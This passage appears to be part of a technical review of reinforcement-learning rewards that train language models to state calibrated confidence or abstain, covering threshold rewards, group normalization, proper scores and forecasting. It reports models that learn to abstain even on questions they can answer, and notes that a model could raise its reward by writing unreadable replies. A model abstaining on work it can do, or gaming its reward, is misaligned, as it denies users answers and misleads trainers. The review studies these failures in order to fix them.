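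When He and colleagues restored the division, the model again abstained about equally often at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. This is good evidence that normalization was a cause of the failure, though probably not the only one. They also tried the original method with groups of 16. On math problems, more of these groups contained all three rewards, but the threshold still had little effect.

Removing the division wasn't enough either. With b fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds during training. This version is closest to the earlier threshold reward, because on average the two differ only by a constant at each threshold. With b fixed at 0, the model separated the thresholds early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. He and colleagues ran each setting only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

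Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) independently found the same weakness in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions with the b = 1 rewards and no division, using thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the training prompts. In testing, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the stated threshold, so the threshold-based reward added no visible control over abstention.

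One reason, which Terven and colleagues point out, is that if every reply in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group mean cancels the change. Their runs were also short, with about 12,000 replies each, compared with about 1.2 million for He and colleagues.

Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate scorer to predict whether its answers were right. A program then applied the threshold. Compared with a filter based on the original model's judgment, the scorer raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

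It is less clear whether a model should learn to apply the cut-off itself or state a confidence and let a program apply the cut-off. In a comparison by He and colleagues, their method put the threshold in the prompt, while the combined Brier reward trained the model to state a confidence. They scored each right answer 1 − t and each wrong one −t, where t is the threshold, and averaged over thresholds. Stated confidences did better with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) and worse with the 30-billion one (0.236 against 0.261). Prompted thresholds allowed finer control, since the 30-billion model trained on them responded to steps of 0.01, while the one trained to state its confidence used only tenths.

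### Models that stop answering

A larger problem can arise even when the threshold is fixed. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and abstaining earns 0. Write s for the model's chance of answering, and v for the log-odds of s, which training adjusts. The expected reward changes with v at the rate

s(1 − s) · [p − (1 − p)λ]

The part in brackets is the average value of answering. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Training therefore barely moves a model that almost always abstains back toward answering, even on questions it would get right.

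Many training setups include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behavior. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull on v contains the same factor s(1 − s), so it weakens as s approaches 0 or 1, which is when the penalty is needed.

A collapse also requires that the model lose points on average by answering everything, and that its parameters link its decisions on different questions. For example, let λ be 4.5, so that answering gains points on average only when p is above 82%. Half of the questions have p = 0.9, and answering them gains 0.45 on average. The other half have p = 0.2, and answering them loses 3.4. Answering everything loses about 1.5 per question, so training first makes the model answer less, and the shared parameters extend this change to the easy questions. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, the easy questions provide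 only a weak push to answer again. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate parameter for each question would not collapse in this way.

As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative value toward zero, so the training curve can make this problem look like progress.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On 500 questions that the model had answered well, its median chance of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. Both results held in all three runs.

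A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, longer than most trainers would wait, and then recovered, though not on every question.

*KARL* (2026) reports the same problem, which it calls the "abstention trap". Early in training, most of the groups that teach the model to abstain contain only wrong answers and abstentions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0.4 for a safe fallback and 0 for an error. In a maze game, the model soon chose the fallback every time, with or without division by the standard deviation. Without the division, Qwen3-1.7B-Base also ended up abstaining on all its math training problems.

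Bottman and Oblomkov found that whether their model learned to abstain depended more on the average value of answering than on its chance of success on each question. Before training, the model broke even on average at a penalty of 2.34 for a wrong answer. At a quarter of that penalty, it should have abstained whenever its chance of success was below 37%, but it abstained on only 1% to 3% of problems. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

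Arora and colleagues avoid the collapse by changing what training maximizes. With c as the reward for abstaining, their objective for each question is

(1 − c) · log(chance of success) + c · log(1 − chance of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the push back toward answering doesn't weaken. One model can learn several levels of caution. It was trained on five, each described in words in the prompt. On AIME problems, the most cautious level lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

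The objective doesn't reproduce the threshold rule exactly, however. If a model answers a question with probability s and is right with probability p when it does, the objective is

(1 − c) · log(sp) + c · log(1 − s(1 − p))

It is highest at s = (1 − c)/(1 − p), or at s = 1 if p is at least c. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.2, the model does best by answering a quarter of the time, whereas under the threshold rule it would always abstain.

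### Why a required confidence avoids the collapse

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence q, and a program applies the threshold only when people use the model. Under the Brier score, the expected reward changes with q at the rate 2(p − q), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This rate approaches 2p as q approaches 0, so training still strongly raises confidence that is too low. Because every question gets an answer that is checked, training also continues to show which questions the model can solve.

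They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on the same mix of questions. Coverage, the share of questions where the model's confidence was above the threshold, rose from 47% to about 80%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

In these runs, a small added layer computed the model's confidence from its internal activations, instead of the model writing it. A model that writes its confidence chooses among tokens, so the fading factor can return if it writes the same number nearly every time. Che and colleagues don't expect models to get stuck at 0 in practice, because models usually start out overconfident. But a model that almost always writes 0.99 could get stuck there, since it would rarely try anything lower. Checking before training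 that stated confidences vary would be a sensible precaution.

They also advise weighting correctness more heavily than the confidence score, and they weighted it twice as heavily. With equal weights, a model that reports q = 0 has no incentive to improve its answers, and if its answers are always wrong, it has no incentive to raise q. In the threshold version, doubling the weight on correctness is equivalent to setting a third of the thresholds to 0 and drawing the rest uniformly, so the answer counts in at least a third of cases, whatever confidence the model states.

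### How much of the trouble comes from randomness

Random thresholds don't appear to be the main obstacle. He and colleagues kept them and got a model that responded to them, while several methods with fixed rewards failed. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives a revealing example. It describes separate training runs with 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a different fixed reward for abstaining in each run:

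| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays when p is below |
|---|---|
| −1 | never |
| −0.9 | 5% |
| −0.75 | 12.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |

The share of questions answered dropped abruptly when the reward for abstaining rose from −1 to −0.9, and raising it further made little difference. The share should have fallen gradually down the table. These runs used TruthRL, which He and colleagues describe as keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division would explain the abrupt drop. At −1, abstaining and answering wrongly receive the same reward, so a group with only those two outcomes provides no training signal. At −0.9, the gap is only 0.1, but the division enlarges it to the same size as any other gap.

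Evidence on random noise in the reward itself is limited. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values. It proves that the noise leaves the average policy gradient unchanged but raises the gradient's variance, and it reports faster and more stable training. This suggests that some noise can be harmless or even useful, perhaps because it breaks ties. But the noise in *ReDit* has the same size whatever the score, whereas a coin flip adds the most noise when the score is near one half. The proof also doesn't cover dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which would enlarge even tiny noise to full size if those rewards would otherwise tie.

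In theory, a hidden random threshold with a required confidence avoids the failures in these experiments, because the model can't abstain and the trainer can leave out the division. The random draw still adds noise. By the earlier estimate, telling a report of 0.8 from one of 0.9 takes about 95,000 answers under the randomized combined reward. The runs by He and colleagues had more than ten times that many answers, while those by Terven and colleagues had about an eighth. A fair test would train the same model on the direct and the randomized combined reward, without normalization and with a number of answers closer to that of He and colleagues.

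## What calibration rewards have done to language models

Several groups have trained language models using a proper score as the numerical reward. A random 0-or-1 reward with the same average gives the same average update, as long as the trainer subtracts a baseline and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so these experiments are the best available guide to what a randomized reward would teach. They don't include the noise of the random draw, but their designs let us estimate how much it would matter.

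### Better calibration at nearly the same accuracy

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions with the combined Brier reward. They used GRPO without the division and sampled 32 answers per question. After each answer, the model wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, then stated its confidence in the answer. For comparison, they trained the same model with a pass/fail reward. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to read the pass/fail model's finished answers and predict whether they were right.

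The table shows ECE and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. "Other tasks" is an average over six datasets that the model was not trained on.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
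|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Pass/fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Pass/fail plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On the other tasks, it halved the calibration error left by pass/fail training, but the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy, 21 points on average, is still large.

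The comparison is a little unfair to the pass/fail model, which was never trained to state a confidence. The researchers added a sentence after its finished answer asking for one. However, when they prompted it to write the same kind of analysis first, its ECE on HotpotQA only fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing an analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the analysis.

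The math results are less favorable. After training on 15,000 Big-Math problems, the combined reward and the classifier both gave an ECE of 0.10 on math and accuracy of about 73%. But the classifier was much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The model trained with the combined reward caught up when it was first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model, but this warm-up lowered accuracy on tasks outside math from 50.9% to 43.8%.

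### Training the confidence alone

Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided any risk to accuracy by leaving the answers out of training. Their model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first answered a trivia question. They then held that answer fixed and trained only the tokens that stated the confidence, using the clipped logarithmic score as the reward. They used PPO, which has no rollout groups and so doesn't divide by a group standard deviation.

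The model was trained on TriviaQA and then tested, without further training, on medical exam questions (MedQA) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA). It was also compared with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

| Test | ECE: untrained | Probe | Trained | AUROC: untrained | Probe | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
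| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.210 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.482 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

On the trivia questions, the probe was about as well calibrated as the trained model, but it transferred much worse to the other two datasets. Training did not improve the model's ECE on CommonsenseQA, although its confidences separated right from wrong answers better than before.

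The method also worked on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The AUROC of the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, rose from 0.60 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, the highest of the four, but its ECE was still 0.148. This kind of error is easy to correct after training. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 are right 65% of the time, a program can replace every 0.8 with 0.65. AUROC doesn't change as long as a higher stated confidence still gets a higher replacement. But this kind of relabeling can't make confidences informative if they don't already separate right answers from wrong ones.

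### Learning the average

A model can also lower its ECE a lot just by learning how often it is right overall. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, report a run where this seems to explain most of the improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 Big-Math problems with the combined Brier reward, then tested it on new Big-Math problems and on GSM8K, which has easier grade-school problems. The last row of the table shows the calculated scores for the same answers if the model had always stated 66% confidence.

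| Model | Big-Math: accuracy | ECE | Brier score | GSM8K: accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail reward | 67% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Combined Brier reward | 66% | 0.03 | 0.22 | 90% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Same answers, always stating 66% | 66% | 0.00 | 0.22 | 90% | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The trained model's confidences varied, since its AUROC was 0.59 on Big-Math and 0.64 on GSM8K, but they scored almost exactly the same as a constant confidence would. On GSM8K, the model trained with the calibration reward had a larger ECE than the model trained with pass/fail rewards. The pass/fail model was confident about everything, which happens to suit easy problems.

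The Brier score gives a reason to expect models to learn to state the base rate. Suppose a model starts out claiming certainty and is right 66% of the time. Moving every report to 66% improves its Brier score by 0.34², or about 0.12. If the model has a 46% chance of being right on half of the questions and an 86% chance on the other half, learning to tell them apart improves the score by only another 0.04. The larger gain is also easier to learn, because the model can make the same change on every question. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, similarly warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage forecasting models to state the base rate.

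Lee and Lee ran a revealing control on their own method. They shuffled the model's finished confidences at random among its answers, which destroys any link between a confidence and the answer it belongs to:

| Confidences | ECE on math | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail training | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Their method, shuffled | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Their method | 0.18 | 0.16 |

As they stress, the real confidences beat the shuffled ones, but the shuffled ones kept more than 90% of the improvement in ECE over pass/fail training. AUROC, or a comparison of the Brier score with that of a constant confidence, is therefore a better guide to the results of calibration training than ECE. On HotpotQA, for instance, the combined reward gave Damani and colleagues a Brier score of 0.21, while always stating the model's overall accuracy would have given 0.235. The difference is a real gain in information,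 but a much smaller one than the drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 suggests.

The trivia results and the competition math results of Wu and colleagues show that models can learn more than just the average.

### A second confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee have the model state two confidences, q for its answer and r for its reasoning. Their reward starts from the combined Brier reward and subtracts 0.4(q − r)² if the answer is right or 0.15r² if it is wrong. The aim is to allow high confidence in an answer only when confidence in the reasoning is also high.

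These extra terms make the reward slightly improper. Its expected value is

p · [1 − (1 − q)² − 0.4(q − r)²] − (1 − p) · [q² + 0.15r²]

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r = kq, where

k = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.3(1 − p))

Doing the same for q then gives

q = 2p / (2 + 0.8p(1 − k))

With p = 0.5, the best report is 0.474, and with p = 0.8 it is 0.779. The shift is always downward and never more than three points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method lowered ECE by four points compared with the plain combined reward, on both math and other tasks. The downward shift could explain part of that gain wherever the model was still overconfident.

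Their experiments are also a useful second test of what the combined Brier reward does to accuracy. The figures are averages over six math benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Pass/fail | Combined Brier | Two confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| Llama-8B (trained on DeepSeek-R1's output) | 33.2% | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% |

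Llama-8B lost more than seven points when trained with the combined reward, far more than in the experiments by Damani and colleagues. The losses are larger when the starting accuracy is lower, which fits the combined reward's weak incentive to improve on hard questions.

Three models are too few to settle the matter, and the averages are noisy. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one of those problems moves the average by more than half a point. The algorithm may also have affected the results. Lee and Lee used GRPO with groups of eight and mention no change to its division by the standard deviation, whereas Damani and colleagues removed that division.

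### Scoring the reasoning along the way

The combined reward did worse still in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). The model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. On five math benchmarks, the version trained with pass/fail rewards had an average ECE of 0.130 when a probe supplied the confidence. The version trained with the combined Brier reward wrote its own confidence, and it had an average ECE of 0.189 and was about one point less accurate.

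This baseline warrants caution. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, was 17.3%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing and less than half the pass/fail model's 36.0%. That looks more like a problem with the format of the replies than a lack of knowledge. The paper's histogram of the baseline's confidences also has a mean of 0.23, whereas the reported accuracy and overconfidence imply a mean of at least 0.57 on every benchmark in the main results. The paper's GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation, which could have added to the baseline's overconfidence if the baseline used the same formula.

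Wang and colleagues propose RLCM, which evaluates the model's reasoning at several points before it ends. At each point, the program cuts the reasoning short, makes the model answer immediately four times, and records how often it is right. A probe predicts that success rate from the model's internal activations. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a small bonus based on how much higher the probe's average confidence is at points where at least half of the forced answers were right than at the other points.

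The margin isn't a proper score, because a point with a 60% success rate counts as good and the bonus is therefore highest when the probe's confidence there is 1. Separate supervised training with the logarithmic score keeps the probe calibrated, and that training doesn't change the language model. RLCM reached an average ECE of 0.091 on the math benchmarks, with accuracy of 61.8% compared with 62.1% for pass/fail training.

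An ablation shows where most of the gain came from. All four versions used a probe and differed only in the bonus:

| Bonus | ECE on AIME 2024 | ECE on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, final answer only | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Margin, final answer only | 0.122 | 0.201 |
| Brier score, several points | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Margin, several points (RLCM) | 0.061 | 0.123 |

With the Brier score, moving from the final answer to several points cut the error on AIME 2024 by 0.160. Replacing the Brier score with the margin then cut it by only 0.003 more, although this change mattered more on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that matching confidence to correctness directly is brittle. However, their Brier bonus trained only the reasoning that the probe reads. It didn't train a model to state a number, so their result is weak evidence against the combined reward.

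The two groups also disagree about whether the combined reward produces confidences that are useful for weighted voting, in which a model answers a question several times and each answer counts in proportion to its confidence. Damani and colleagues found that weighted voting beat a plain majority vote. In tests by Wang and colleagues, weighting lowered the combined-reward model's accuracy from 68.3% to 67.5% but raised RLCM's from 73.3% to 74.8%.

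### Supervised training as a rival

When a program can check which answers are right, it can also train confidence by supervised learning, which avoids sampling noise. The probes and classifiers above are examples, and they often match reinforcement learning on the kind of question they were trained on. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested four further models, the probe had the lower ECE on all four, while the reward-trained model had the higher AUROC on three.

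The study by Gan and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest comparison of the two kinds of training. The sampled Brier reward did about as well as supervised training, and the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy includes zero. But the reward-trained model gave more confident answers to questions that lacked the necessary evidence (21.6% against 17.5%).

A further experiment helps to interpret that last difference. When Gan and colleagues dropped the Brier score from the supervised training and kept only the logarithmic one, the share of confident answers to unanswerable questions rose to 20.0%. Since supervised training with a single score also did worse than training with both, the choice of score may explain much of the difference, and there is little sign that learning from sampled rewards was harmful in itself. (Because of their supervised warm-up, the reward-trained runs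 don't show that the reward would work from scratch.)

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* finds that supervised fine-tuning improves calibration, while reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards (RLVR) worsens it. The paper studies decision tasks and measures confidence as the probability of the final decision token.

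### One random outcome per question

Forecasting is harder than answering questions because the outcome is partly luck. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state a team's chance of winning an NFL game, given the situation at one point in the game. Each situation comes with only one result, so if a team with an 80% chance loses, the Brier reward favors low forecasts for that situation, even though 80% was right.

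Training on these single results made the forecasts poorly calibrated, which Singh and colleagues blame on noise in the outcomes. The model's written reasoning also became incoherent. After an unlucky outcome, training makes the argument behind the forecast less likely, and an unlucky draw carries the same risk.

To reduce the noise, they replaced the outcome with an empirical win rate, which is how often teams in similar situations had won. If that rate equals the true chance p, the average update doesn't change, because the luck in the outcomes adds only a constant to the average Brier score. This is like replacing a random reward with its mean, except that it averages over the outcome instead of the draw. When p = 0.8, a trainer needs about 256 comparisons to tell a forecast of 0.8 from one of 0.9 if a single outcome decides each comparison, but only one if the exact win rate does.

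An estimated rate has its own error. If it comes from 100 independent past games and the true chance is 80%, its standard error is four percentage points. Longer training doesn't remove this error, because the program uses the same estimate every time. The model may also learn to ignore details that the estimate leaves out, such as an injured quarterback.

To protect the reasoning, Singh and colleagues either had the model forecast without reasoning or used a gradient mask, which applies the update only to the tokens that state the forecast. Bani-Harouni and colleagues similarly trained only the confidence tokens. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* uses separate advantages for correctness and confidence, which is a milder approach.

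With the win rate as its target and no written reasoning, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market. It was better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model with no special training, but the two had the same Brier score, so the general-purpose model must have been somewhat better at separating likely wins from likely losses. A simple table-based estimator also reached that Brier score, as expected, since the reward taught the model to reproduce win rates of this kind. The market still did slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information that the other forecasters lacked.

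The gain from the new target doesn't prove that noise was the main problem. Dividing by the group's standard deviation pushes confidence toward 0 and 1, and if the training did this, a fixed win rate would also have removed that push.

A trainer could try something similar with ordinary questions by scoring each confidence against the share of the group's answers that passed. This would teach the model how hard a question is for it, but would not reward it for noticing which of its answers are wrong. There would therefore be no reason to expect AUROC within a question to improve.

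A reward without outcome noise doesn't guarantee success either. *inkling-calibration*, a pilot project, used the Brier score to train a model called Inkling on poker win probabilities computed by a solver. According to the project, Inkling's forecasts were too close to the average before training, and training at that scale didn't correct this. One small pilot is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the Brier score being flat near the honest report.

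Forecasting runs also need a reward for replies that contain no readable probability. Turtel and colleagues describe two options, −1 and a milder −0.25. An honest forecast earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is never below −0.25, so even under the milder penalty an unreadable reply does no better than an honest forecast. But a model that states 0.9 when p = 0.5 earns −0.41 on average, so under the milder penalty it could raise its reward by writing nonsense, which the −1 penalty prevents.

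### How much noise a random draw would add

How much a random 0-or-1 reward would slow these experiments down depends on their design. In the HotpotQA run by Damani and colleagues, each confidence belonged to a different attempt at the question, so most of the noise already came from whether the attempt happened to be right. By the earlier estimate, telling 0.8 from 0.9 takes 37,100 comparisons with the direct combined reward and 47,700 with the randomized one, or 29% more. Their run sampled about 640,000 answers, so a randomized version should give similar results with moderately longer training.

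Randomizing the score would increase the number of comparisons needed more in the trivia experiment by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, because their clipped logarithmic score has a wide range. With p = 0.8, telling a confidence of 0.8 from 0.9 on separate answers takes about 2,200 comparisons with the direct score and about 13,500, or six times as many, with the randomized one.

Using an empirical win rate as the target would greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to distinguish two forecasts. If the target is exactly 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 always gets a 1 under the Brier-based draw, and a forecast of 0.9 gets a 1 in 99% of cases. About 400 comparisons are then enough to tell them apart, compared with 11,000 when each forecast has its own random outcome and its own draw.

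These estimates assume a plain policy gradient. PPO limits each update, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Both steps break the exact match between direct and randomized rewards, so the experiments by Lee and Lee and by Wang and colleagues are a less certain guide.

The choice of score is open to further testing. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five scores as rewards, including two from the beta family. A trainer can turn these two into 0-or-1 rewards by drawing the confidence threshold from a beta distribution. Beta(2,8) puts 93% of the thresholds below 0.4, so it suits forecasts of unlikely events. Beta(8,8) puts 90% of them between 0.3 and 0.7. Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution, which gives the Brier score.

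Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the larger Qwen3-32B with proper scores on real events and improved its Brier score, and Ye and colleagues improved GLM-4.5-Air once they removed the division. No published experiment seems to have tested these rewards on the strongest current models. Those models might benefit more, if better models can predict their own mistakes more accurately. In Lee and Lee's tests, the same combined reward gave Qwen2.5-7B an AUROC of 0.58 on math and the newer Qwen3-8B 0.76. Part of that lead was there without the calibration reward, since their AUROCs were 0.45 and 0.66 after pass/fail training.
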